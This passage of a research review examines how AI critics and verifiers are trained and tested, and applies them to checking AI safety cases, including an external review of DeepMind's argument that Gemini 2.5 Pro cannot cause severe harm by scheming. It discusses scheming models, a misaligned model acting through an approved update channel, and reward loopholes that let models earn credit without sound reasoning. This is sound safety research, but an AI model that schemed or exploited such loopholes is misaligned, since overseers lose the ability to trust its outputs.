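| Sound proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accept only if eight runs agree | 79.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% |

Rewarding the verifier for its reasons helped only slightly, and with so few proofs the difference could be chance. The balance of sound and flawed proofs in the training data had a much larger effect. Adding mostly flawed proofs made the verifier reject more proofs, both sound and flawed. Then adding about 1,200 sound proofs raised its acceptance of sound proofs above the level before training, while it rejected only slightly fewer flawed ones. Kong and colleagues made these sound proofs by having models repair flawed ones using the experts' corrections, then having strong models check the results. Many training proofs therefore had a close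 counterpart with the opposite verdict.

Requiring eight approvals led the verifier to reject few additional sound proofs, because its verdicts on the same sound proof were consistent. If the eight verdicts had been independent, it would have accepted only about 19% of sound proofs.

On a larger set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed ones, but it rejected only 55.1% of them with an explanation that agreed well enough with the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore lacked an adequate explanation, yet a reward based only on the verdict would have given them full marks.

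Laboratories increasingly use such judges to train other models. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) says that DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own judge during training and that Kimi K3 uses a judge that compares answers in pairs. It adds that neither developer reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers scored at 0.8 are right.

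Agnihotri and Kapoor's own verifier assigns each step a probability of being the first error, without writing a critique, and scored 77.2 on *ProcessBench*. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B using the verifier's estimate of the probability that a final answer is correct, and the model's accuracy on MATH problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key raised it to 76.9%. On problems that Qwen3-1.7B mostly failed, the verifier was overconfident, giving answers an average 28% chance of being right when only 17% were. A critic with reliable probabilities would let users choose how many false alarms to tolerate, but these results suggest that the probabilities are least reliable on hard problems.

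### Choosing between answering and objecting

Critics judge solutions, but a model that receives a faulty question has to decide whether to attempt one. Ahn and colleagues used imitation, without a reward, to train DeIllusionLLM to choose between answering and checking.

Qwen2.5-72B answered each of 14,408 FaultyScience questions once and judged each question's validity once, and these replies were the training examples. Each reply opened with a marker showing whether the model was answering or checking. This marker counted as much towards the training loss as all the text after it, so that the choice between answering and checking would still influence training when the reply was long. Answering examples had a weight of 0.6 and checking examples a weight of 1.

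Rejections of faulty questions rose from 10.8% to 67.8%, while accuracy on the two ordinary benchmarks barely changed. The trained model answered 78 of the 187 questions about causation correctly, down from 80, and 152 of the 448 hard science questions, down from 153.

These figures are encouraging, but the training data contain little that would teach the model to tell sound questions from faulty ones. Every question came from FaultyScience, and each appeared with both markers. If a model fitted the markers perfectly, it would check with probability 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5%, on every training question, faulty or sound.

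The version trained on GPT-4's replies used the checking marker more often on faulty questions. It did so on 54% of the FaultyScience questions, compared with 32% of the causation questions and 20% of the hard science questions, though it usually still answered the sound questions after using the marker. The difference could partly reflect writing style, because students wrote the faulty questions and the sound ones came from polished benchmarks. Training and testing on sound versions of the faulty questions would help to rule this out.

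### Counterexamples that a program can check

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refute false mathematical statements. They took 6,748 undergraduate theorems and removed one condition at a time. For example, no even number greater than 2 is prime. Without the condition "greater than 2", the statement is false, and 2 is a counterexample.

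Removing a condition doesn't always make a theorem false, so Gemini 3.1 Pro filtered the resulting statements. For each one that remained, it wrote a small Python program to test whether a proposed counterexample meets the statement's conditions and violates its conclusion. This left 4,707 false statements. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions and agreed with 173.

Zouak and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 1,000 correct counterexamples, then used reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. The partial-credit reward gives some points for meeting the remaining conditions and more for violating the conclusion, and penalises the reply "none". The outcome reward gives 1 for violating the conclusion and 0 for any other readable reply, including "none". Both penalise replies that the program can't read.

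They also tested the model on 347 true theorems. In one test they used the training prompt, which asks for a counterexample, so the right reply is "none". In the other they asked directly whether the theorem is true. The table shows one full training run.

| Training | False statements refuted | True theorems recognised, training prompt | True theorems recognised, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
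| None | 30% | 27% | 36% |
| Imitation | 35% | 0% | 21% |
| Imitation, then partial credit | 50% | 34% | 73% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 50% | 65% | 84% |

Training by imitation seriously harmed the model. It was trained only on false statements with counterexamples, so it produced supposed counterexamples to true theorems too. When asked directly whether these theorems were true, it called 70% of them false. This happened in all four training runs and in a second model, Gemma-3-4B.

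Reinforcement learning repaired the damage without adding any true theorems. Under the partial-credit reward, a failed counterexample that met all the remaining conditions earned 0.35, while "none" earned −0.20, so the model learned to keep guessing. Under the outcome reward, both earned 0, so the model could answer "none" without penalty when it found no counterexample. Over four runs, the average recognition rate under the training prompt was 33% with the partial-credit reward and 66% with the outcome reward. On the direct question, the difference was 4 points and varied widely between runs.

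The model trained with the outcome reward replied "none" to only 10% of the false statements, so it didn't simply learn to give that reply to everything. But part of its improvement over the untrained model comes from finishing its answers more often. On the direct question, the untrained model ran out of space before giving a verdict on 62% of the theorems and wrongly called only 2.6% false.

The outcome reward also has a loophole, because a counterexample that violates the conclusion earns full marks even if it breaks one of the remaining conditions. For the statement about even numbers, 3 would earn the same reward as 2 because it is prime, although it isn't even. About 9% of the trained model's replies on the test had this fault. Requiring every remaining condition to hold would close the loophole without bringing back partial credit.

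### A proposal for unit errors and zero divisors

The following proposal would combine these methods to train a critic that detects dimensional errors and singular denominators.

1. **Generate sound derivations.** A program builds short calculations from known formulas, with a unit and an allowed range for every quantity. It checks the units, the algebra and every divisor, and a language model then writes the calculation out as ordinary prose.
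2. **Plant one fault.** For a unit error, the program might invert the ratio in the pendulum formula and carry the mistake through to the final number. For a singular denominator, it might change the range of frequencies for a driven spring.
3. **Certify the fault.** The program confirms that the units clash at the altered step, or finds an allowed value that makes the divisor zero.
4. **Keep the sound twin.** The critic reads the two versions separately, so it can't find the fault by comparing them.
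5. **Score both.** The critic earns a point only if it accepts the sound version and, in the flawed one, marks the right step and gives a reason that a program can check.

For the frictionless spring with a stiffness of 400 newtons per metre and a mass of 4 kilograms, the divisor is 400 − 4ω². A calculation for frequencies ω from 11 to 13 radians per second is sound. Changing the range to 9–11 makes it flawed, because the divisor is zero at ω = 10. The critic would have to name that value, which the program can check by substitution.

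The ranges alone must not reveal the fault, the way the numbers did in four of the five families in Yang and Wang's original test. If some springs have a stiffness of 576 newtons per metre instead, the divisor is zero at 12 radians per second, so the range from 11 to 13 is the flawed one for those springs. The critic then has to examine the divisor to tell which range is safe.

Scoring the sound and flawed versions of an argument as a pair would stop a critic from earning marks by always giving the same verdict. If each version were scored separately, a critic that accepted everything would get half the marks, and so would one that rejected everything if the reward ignored reasons, whereas joint scoring would give both critics zero. A weak critic might fail every pair at first, leaving it no successful replies to learn from. It could start by imitating good reviews of both sound and flawed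 versions. Including both should avoid the collapse that Zouak and colleagues saw after training only on false statements.

The same pairs could train a solver to reject questions. If the solver is asked for the largest amplitude of the 400-newton-per-metre spring under a force of 20 newtons, at driving frequencies between 11 and 13 radians per second, it should answer 0.24 metres. If the range is 9 to 11 radians per second, it should reply that the frictionless formula gives no maximum.

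Nobody appears to have published a training run of this kind for unit errors or singular denominators, although a small or very recent project could exist. The closest work covers separate parts of it. McAleese and colleagues planted faults, Kong and colleagues added repaired proofs, and Zouak and colleagues used programs to check counterexamples.

The hardest step may be having a language model write the calculations as prose, because it could correct the planted fault or add a new one. Comparing the equations in the finished text with the original program would catch some of these changes. McAleese and colleagues warn that planted bugs differ from those models make naturally, so a fair test would also need unit errors and zero divisors from real calculations.

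## Whether the skill carries over to other kinds of argument

A critic trained on unit errors and division by zero would be more useful if it also became better at noticing other faults, such as a conclusion that depends on an unstated assumption. Machine-learning researchers call this carryover "transfer".

### What a transfer test needs

A good way to test for transfer is to train a critic on one class of error and test it on another. Suppose a model is trained on derivations with unit errors and tested on arguments with contradictory data. Its score means little unless it is compared with the same model's score before training and the score of a copy trained directly on the same number of examples with contradictory data. If the untrained model finds 40% of the contradictions, the directly trained copy finds 80%, and the model trained on unit errors finds 50%, then training on unit errors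 produced 10 of the 40 percentage points gained by direct training, a transfer share of 25%.

All three models also have to judge sound arguments, because practice on any kind of error could simply make a critic object more often. Another useful control is a copy trained on the answer format but not on finding errors. In the counterexample experiment, Zouak and colleagues' untrained model often ran out of space before giving a verdict, and fixing a problem like that can be mistaken for teaching a new skill.

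Ideally, tests of transfer would vary the subject and the class of error separately. When a critic trained on mathematics is tested on chemistry, the facts are new but many of the arithmetic errors are the same. Nearly all the published studies change the subject without controlling which errors appear, so they provide only indirect evidence about transfer between classes of error.

### From mathematics to science

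The closest kind of transfer is from easy mathematics to hard mathematics. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) derives a "critic vector" from models' internal activations on grade-school problems. Adding the vector while a model checked solutions to competition problems from *ProcessBench* raised accuracy and F1 in every model tested, and subtracting it lowered them. The vector may strengthen a general ability to detect errors, or it may only make models stricter, which would also raise the scores of a model that accepts too many solutions.

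In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to a full transfer test with a training method called SCRIT. Qwen2.5-72B reads a solution alongside a correct reference solution, then writes a critique and a correction. The same model checks the correction, and only critiques whose corrections pass become training data. The reference is included because the model tended to approve wrong solutions without it. The critic does not see the reference during training or testing.

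Tang and colleagues trained one critic on 170,000 examples from mathematics and another on 10,000 from science. The table shows how often each critic ended up with the right answer after reading a mixture of right and wrong solutions.

| Critic | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.2% | 52.8% |
| Trained on mathematics | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Trained on science | 61.8% | 67.4% |

Training on mathematics raised the science score by 8.6 points, which is 59% of the 14.6-point gain from training on science. The science critic had far fewer training examples, so the amount of data can't explain its lead.

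The mathematics column is less reliable. It gives 60.2% for the untrained critic and 64.5% for the one trained on mathematics, but the paper's results for individual tests average 60.6% and 62.5%, and only these averages fit the paper's overall scores. If the averages are right, the critic trained on science did almost as well on mathematics as the critic trained on mathematics.

Most of the improvement in science came on one test, MMLU-STEM, where the score of the critic trained on mathematics rose from 42.1% to 64.7%. Its score rose from 85.2% to 90.1% on ARC-C, which has school science questions, and fell from 31.1% to 29.5% on GPQA, which has graduate-level ones. MMLU-STEM includes several mathematics subjects, so part of the gain there may not be transfer to science.

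The score measures whether the critic corrects the answer, not whether it finds the error. The science tests are multiple-choice, mostly with four options, so a critic that rejects a wrong answer without knowing why still has about a one-in-three chance of guessing the right one.

### From planted errors to natural ones

In a side experiment for SCRIT, Tang and colleagues had the model insert errors into correct solutions and learn from critiques of those errors. After 170,000 examples, the critic's average test score fell from the untrained model's 53.0% to 49.0%. The same number of examples made by comparing solutions with a reference raised it to 58.3%. The inserted errors were mostly simple arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables, and were less varied than the errors in the test solutions.

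Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported a similarly disappointing result in *VersaPRM*. They asked a model to rewrite steps of correct solutions to include errors such as false assumptions or contradictions of earlier steps. Adding these steps to a verifier's training data brought no significant improvement.

CriticGPT benefited from planted bugs, but human contractors wrote them and made sure they weren't too easy. Planting errors can evidently work if they are varied and hard enough. A program that plants errors only by inverting the ratio in the pendulum formula would probably teach a critic to look for inverted ratios.

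### Critiques in the prompt

A model can also learn from critiques without any change to its weights. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, collected wrong answers from small models. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the type of mistake in each answer and wrote a critique. When a larger model receives a new question, its prompt includes up to five of these critiques, chosen to cover mistakes that the smaller models in its family often make.

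Wu and colleagues tested critiques from mathematics on science questions from GPQA, and critiques from GPQA on mathematics questions. The table combines these results with scores from elsewhere in the paper for prompts that contained five correct examples and no critiques. The scores in the two columns come from different models.

| Critiques in the prompt | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 68.6% |
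| From the other subject | 58.4% | 72.6% |
| From the same subject | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| From both | 59.5% | 74.1% |

Critiques from the other subject provided 62% of the gain in mathematics and 69% of the gain in science. However, generic critiques that Wu and colleagues didn't match to likely mistakes raised the mathematics score to about 57.3%. Nearly half of the cross-subject gain in mathematics might therefore come from seeing any critique.

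Some of the paper's figures also conflict with its stated method. Wu and colleagues say that each model answered each question once, with no randomness. They report a score of 26.5% on the 2024 AIME, but the exam has 30 problems, so 7 correct answers would give 23.3% and 8 would give 26.7%. They may have averaged several runs without mentioning it. Either way, differences of a point or two in their tables deserve some caution.

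Wu and colleagues suggest that wrong assumptions, missing constraints and skipped steps occur in every subject, while misused formulas and confused scientific concepts need critiques from the same subject. That is plausible, but they don't report results for each type of mistake. Their test also measures whether the larger model solves the question, without requiring it to find an error in someone else's argument.

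### When better answers are weak evidence

Other studies report that training on critiques or checks improves performance well outside the training material. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o, mostly of mathematics solutions. The model's score on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates replies to everyday requests out of 10, rose from 4.79 to 6.49. Its score on IF_Eval, which measures whether replies follow instructions such as those on length and format, rose from 26.6% to 33.5%.

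Neither benchmark measures error-finding. A model can write a helpful email of the requested length even if it can't tell a sound argument from a flawed one. The trained model also answered these requests without writing a critique. When Wang and colleagues had models critique and revise their own answers, the models missed real errors, marked correct solutions as wrong, and produced worse results than when they answered directly.

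*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) used checks closer to the structural ones. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to grade-school problems, and a program kept a solution only if its answer was right and it passed three further tests. At least 80% of the arithmetic had to be correct, the intermediate values had to be consistent, and counts of people or objects had to be whole and not negative. After five rounds of training on the solutions that passed, the model's accuracy on harder mathematics rose from 45.5% to 51.2%. When the program kept every solution with a right answer, accuracy reached only 46.2%.

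The gain was larger in algebra and number theory than in geometry and combinatorics, where Zhang notes that arithmetic checks are less informative. Zouak and colleagues also found that learning to refute false theorems improved performance on four ordinary benchmarks when the model was trained with reinforcement learning, but not with imitation. These results suggest that training on checks can make a model reason more carefully. But the results are poor evidence that the model gets better at finding someone else's errors, because that skill is only weakly related to solving problems.

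### From mathematics to law and history

Zeng and colleagues tested transfer to more distant subjects, using verifiers that had learned to judge steps in mathematics solutions. For each question in another subject, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions, and a verifier scored each one by its weakest step. The answer with the highest total score across its solutions was selected. If three solutions scoring 0.2 each give answer A and two scoring 0.7 each give answer B, then B wins by 1.4 to 0.6, although more solutions give A.

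The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary majority vote and the change, in percentage points, when each of two verifiers weighted the votes.

| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
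| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Each subject had at most 150 questions, so one question is worth about 0.7 points. Qwen's verifier therefore gained the equivalent of about seven questions in mathematics and less than one in law.

A verifier can still help in law. Zeng and colleagues trained their own, VersaPRM, on solutions from all 14 subjects in the benchmark. In another comparison, they report that it improved on the majority vote in law by 7.9%, against 1.3% for Qwen's verifier. If VersaPRM stands in for a directly trained verifier, the transfer share from mathematics to law is about 16%.

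A verifier trained on a random mixture of subjects worked better in subjects other than mathematics, and slightly better in mathematics too, than one trained on an equal amount of mathematics alone. Both training sets used the same question format, so familiarity with the format can't explain the benefit of varied training.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, found that the verifier's design also matters. Verifiers that only output a score did much worse when trained on a single subject, even when tested on that subject. Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning before scoring lost little. Across the 14 subjects, the most reliable design wrote one verdict on the whole solution, although step-by-step verifiers had been competitive in mathematics.

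Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to length. If a verifier wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject a sound five-step solution about 10% of the time and a sound 50-step solution about 64% of the time. They also point to solutions that contain a mistake but later recover from it. A step verifier rejects these, and their test counts the rejection as wrong because the final answer is right. That scoring is reasonable for choosing answers, but the verifier did find a real error, so this part of the result doesn't show that it is a worse critic.

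*RLPR* (2025) gives a smaller example of the same gap between subjects. A verifier fine-tuned to judge answers ranked a right answer above a wrong one (50% by chance) about 92% of the time on mathematics questions, but only 69% of the time on general ones.

The rule that training in a nearby domain helps most has at least one exception. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares models trained by reinforcement learning in different domains and has each one judge its own reasoning. The model trained to use tools was the best judge overall, with scores of 95.3 in mathematics and 99.4 in code. Using tools over many turns may teach a model to notice when something has gone wrong. But each model judged different solutions, and a model that makes few mistakes can often be right by approving its own work.

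### Learning to decline other questions

Rejecting a faulty question may transfer even less easily. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) taught small models to decline unanswerable questions about when events happened. Imitation training led them to decline somewhat more unanswerable questions of other kinds. Reinforcement learning made them overconfident, and the paper concludes that the ability is hard to generalise.

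A proper test of whether the skill carries over needs several kinds of unanswerable question, plus answerable ones for comparison. The 8,220 prompts in the evaluation from *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) include false premises, ambiguous requests, matters of opinion and questions that nobody can answer yet, and about 55% of the prompts are answerable.

Even with this design, the model learned to give the same reply, "I don't know", when a question has no answer and when it is too hard. The benchmark counts the second case as a mistake, since the question is answerable. Someone checking a calculation would want to know which case applies, because only the first is a reason to doubt the calculation.

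### Labelling scientific arguments

Arguments in ordinary prose are even further from worked mathematics. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) tested models on seven tasks drawn from research papers, grant proposals and peer reviews. In one task, a model reads a sentence from an author's reply to a reviewer and decides whether the author agrees, disputes the point or is making no argument. OpenAI's o3, which was strong at mathematics, got 49.5% right. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 32.5%, about the same as guessing.

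They then trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters directly on such tasks, first with worked explanations by Gemini and then with reinforcement learning. The trained 3B model judged the author's stance better than o3 did. This suggests that being good at mathematics doesn't guarantee being good at reading arguments, but some of the difference may come only from familiarity with the labels. A polite sentence that half concedes a point could fit more than one category, and the small model had seen how the annotators decide such cases.

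The paper's other scores are weaker evidence. The measures for replies written by the models compare their wording or meaning with a human reply, so a well-phrased reply with a bad argument can score well. On the task of deciding whether a sentence is evidence for a claim, one version of the trained 1B model had an accuracy of 99.5% and an F1 of 33.25%. A model that always answered "not enough information" would get exactly these scores if that answer were right 99.5% of the time and F1 were averaged over the three possible answers.

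Even a perfect score on these tasks wouldn't show that a model can find flaws, because a model can know that an author disputes a criticism without knowing whether the author is right. The study also tests little transfer. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona left one question-answering task out of reinforcement learning and report that performance on it improved anyway, but the models had already practised it in the earlier training stage, and in one table the 1B model's scores on it fell slightly. The paper's models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better without special training.

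### Habits and knowledge

The transfer shares fall from roughly 60–70% between mathematics and science to about 16% between mathematics and law. The studies use different models and measures, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

One likely reason is that a critic needs relevant knowledge as well as a habit of checking. The habit may carry over to a legal argument, but a critic that doesn't know the relevant rule can't tell when the argument misstates it. Zeng and colleagues found some support for this when they trained two verifiers on the same 14 subjects. The verifier built on a model specialised in mathematics did worse than the one built on a general model, which they attribute to the mathematics model's narrower knowledge.

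If that explanation is right, the skill should transfer best for faults that are visible in the text itself, as Wu and colleagues suggest for missing constraints. Division by zero is a good candidate. Suppose someone claims that a road-safety programme cut accidents by at least 30% in every district, but some districts had no accidents beforehand. The percentage change in those districts is undefined, and a critic trained to check which values a divisor can take might detect this without any knowledge of road safety. Checking units seems less likely to help with arguments that contain few measured quantities.

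Nobody appears to have tested either prediction. An experiment could train one critic only on unit errors and another only on zero divisors, then test each on arguments with the other fault, contradictory data and missing assumptions. Until then, training on a mixture is safer. Mixed data helped Zeng and colleagues' verifiers in every group of subjects, and Wu and colleagues' models scored at most 0.3 points lower with mixed critiques than with critiques from the right subject.

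## Checking flawed safety arguments

A critic trained on unit errors and zero divisors could be used to check arguments that an AI system is safe. Developers can present such an argument as a safety case, which *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes as a clearly structured argument, backed by evidence, that aims to show a system is safe enough for a particular use.

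Engineers have written safety cases for decades. A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs as Judges*. Safety cases for AI systems are harder to write. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional methods assume a system with clear boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing, and that modern AI systems have none of these.

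### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case divides one main claim into smaller claims and supports those with evidence. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. For example, a safety case might claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. One defeater, given by Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) in *Defeater Cards*, is that the drone may meet unexpected turbulence higher up. They distinguish defeaters, which target weaknesses in the argument, from fault trees, which trace the events that could lead to an accident.

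Some defeaters give a reason to think a claim is false, and others only show that the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose a drone's battery monitor reads 90%, and its operator concludes that it has enough charge for a flight. A faulty component that drains the battery is a defeater of the first kind. A badly calibrated monitor is of the second kind, because the battery may have enough charge, but the reading is no longer good evidence of it. Unit errors and zero divisors are usually of the second kind too, because they show that a calculation fails to support its conclusion, which might still be true.

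### A constructed example

The following safety argument is invented. A chatbot receives a million requests a day, and 10 of them are seriously harmful. A filter blocks harmful requests but misses 1% of them, so the number that get through is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The company has set a limit of 1 and concludes that the chatbot is safe enough.

The 0.1 is per day, but the limit is per year. Converted to a yearly rate, 0.1 becomes 36.5, far above the limit. Both numbers are rates, so a program that compares only dimensions would accept the comparison, but one that also tracks units, like Allen's, would reject it. A critic reading the company's report would first have to work out the two units, which might appear on different pages.

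The company also requires that the chatbot cause at most 1.5 times as many incidents as the version it replaces. In 100 days of testing, the new version caused 2 incidents and the old one caused none, so the ratio is 2/0, which is undefined. Software that follows Lean's convention would return 0, and the new version would pass. Adding 0.000001 to the divisor to avoid the error would give a ratio of 2 million.

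Neither number is meaningful. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, a version that causes none in 100 days could still have a true rate of about 11 a year, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The test was therefore too short to apply the rule.

After correcting the first mistake, the company adds a second filter that also misses 1% of harmful requests. It multiplies the two miss rates to get 0.01%, which gives 0.365 harmful requests a year, well below the limit. The units are now right and no divisor is zero, but the conclusion may still be badly wrong. The correct formula is

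P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The company used the second filter's miss rate for all harmful requests, but it needed the rate for those the first filter had already missed. Two filters trained on similar data may well miss the same requests, such as those in a rare language.

| Second filter's miss rate on requests the first missed | Both filters miss | Harmful requests let through per year |
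|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent filters) | 0.01% | 0.365 |
| 2.74% | 0.0274% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 18.25 |
| 100% | 1% | 36.5 |

A critic could flag this step by its form. Some proof assistants require a proof that each divisor is nonzero, and a checker could similarly require a reason for independence wherever an argument multiplies two probabilities. That would expose the missing premise, but only data could show whether it is true. To show with 95% confidence that the second filter is good enough, the company would need to test it on about 108 harmful requests that got past the first filter, and the second filter would have to catch them all. Ordinary traffic would take about three years to produce that many.

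### An external review of a real safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers don't want. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances and how to use that knowledge) and the stealth of a top human, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities because it did poorly on tests of them.

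Barrett and colleagues reviewed this safety case in an April 2026 paper. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months. They tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the safety case authors' natural bias towards their own conclusion. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement.

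The safety case doesn't define "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". To continue, the reviewers had to define severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also found inferences with no stated justification, and evidence cited without explaining why it supported the claims.

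Their most damaging objection is to the premise that severe harm requires top human-level stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The update required no stealth because it went through an approved channel and the ordinary controls failed. A misaligned model with access to such a channel might not need much stealth either.

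The evidence about situational awareness was also weaker than it looked. Nine of the 11 tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, so Barrett and colleagues counted only about three distinct tests. Treating all 11 as distinct would resemble the mistake with the two filters, since nine similar tests can all miss the same ability. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the two abilities in real use.

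These criticisms hold the safety case to the standards for a deployment decision. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or meant it as research. They also praised it for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses.

### How many of the faults show in the form

The appendices to the review list seven faults in how the safety case presents its argument, then 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already noted. The table shows how I classified both lists, though others might classify some items differently. I counted a fault as visible in the form if a checker who knew nothing about AI could find it by looking for undefined terms, contradictory statements or missing parts.

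| | Total | Dimensional errors | Visible in the form | Need outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation faults | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Defeaters | 20 | 0 | 3 | 17 |

The first row is unsurprising, because that appendix checks whether the safety case follows the rules of a notation for arguments. One of the seven is arguably a false alarm. The reviewers object that the second part of the argument has the form "the model lacks this ability or that one", which their guidance discourages. But if severe harm requires both abilities, lacking either one is enough to rule it out.

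In the second row, the three visible defeaters are a main claim broader than the argument for it, a claim about human oversight that cites threat modelling the paper doesn't provide, and a pass mark with no justification. The tests also mostly covered the model alone, but the main claim is about the model together with its tools and monitors. This mismatch might count as a fourth visible defeater if each piece of evidence were labelled with the system tested, much as Taylor labels each measurement with its frame, because a checker could then catch it.

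The two lists overlap, so adding the rows would count some faults twice. The table also weights every fault equally, although the objection to the stealth premise matters more than most, and finding a counterexample required knowing about incidents such as the CrowdStrike failure.

The safety case has no dimensional errors because it contains very little calculation. That could change if developers follow Barrett and colleagues' recommendation to set numerical targets for risk and estimate how much risk remains, because they would then have to compare rates and calculate ratios.

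The review itself contains three errors that a check of its form could have caught. Two of them involve dollar amounts. Its second example of severe harm is the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million in 2012 because of faulty code, but that is less than half of the reviewers' own threshold. One appendix also gives the revenue of Google's cloud division as $400 billion, the figure the review gives elsewhere for the whole company.

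The third slip is a missing unit. The review says that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, but it doesn't say whether this is per hour, per request or some other unit. For the invented chatbot with a million requests a day, one in a billion per request would mean 0.365 failures a year, about 40,000 times as many as one in a billion per hour. None of these slips overturns the review's conclusions, but they show that careful specialists can miss such errors.

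### Language models as reviewers

Researchers have tested whether models can find defeaters, but mostly with models that are now old. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two safety cases and asked it for every defeater it could find. The safety case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams had 61 claims and 103 known defeaters, and the one for a drone's battery had 6 claims and 20 known defeaters.

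GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the known defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. Many of the misses involved unstated assumptions. For example, one CERN claim depends on detecting the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. The analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model's output assumed that it was. The model also produced five plausible new defeaters for the drone, including repeated attacks by birds, which do happen.

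*CoDefeater* doesn't report how many of the model's suggestions were useless, though it mentions some far-fetched ones, such as budget constraints. False alarms are hard to define here because someone can raise a doubt about almost any claim, but an analyst would still have to read every suggestion.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, studied how well people agree on the quality of such suggestions. They used defeaters that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study, 75 for a car's adaptive cruise control and 97 for the CERN system. (The paper gives the total as both 171 and 172.) Two reviewers scored how well each defeater stated what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. A score of 0 meant absent or unacceptable, 1 meant generic, and 2 meant specific and reasonable.

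Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two people agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the cruise control, the reviewers gave the same score for "why" to 42 of the 75 defeaters, or 56%. Given how often each reviewer used each score, chance alone would produce 57% agreement, so kappa is (0.56 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57), or about −0.02.

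| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

These values are low, but the reviewers rarely disagreed about whether a defeater gave any acceptable reason, since only 4 of their 344 scores for "why" were 0. They mostly disagreed about whether a reason was generic or specific. Kappa was higher in *CoDefeater* (0.81), probably because the raters had the easier task of matching suggestions to a list.

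Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the scores and report an average F1 of 0.84. That number is less impressive than it looks, because they tested the program mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had scored differently and seem to have counted a prediction as right if it matched either reviewer. If one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2, either prediction would count as right. For the cruise control's "why" scores, the program was right 92% of the time by this measure, but it matched the first reviewer only 50% of the time and the second 56%. It also gave a 2 in about nine out of ten cases, so a program that always answered 2 might have done nearly as well.

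Yu and colleagues asked four models to review whole arguments. Each model reviewed four assurance cases (a category that includes safety cases) from medicine, cars and computing. With four criteria, three kinds of prompt and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews. The models rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average ratings were similar, mostly around 3, but they didn't agree about individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

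The researchers had no list of known faults to compare the reviews with, so one of them rated each review's usefulness from 1 (most useful) to 5 (least useful). The next table gives the average ratings for a prompt that listed the steps of a review but included no example.

| Model | Following the argument | Structural errors | Clarity and completeness | Finding defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.15 | 1.55 | 3.15 | 2.70 |
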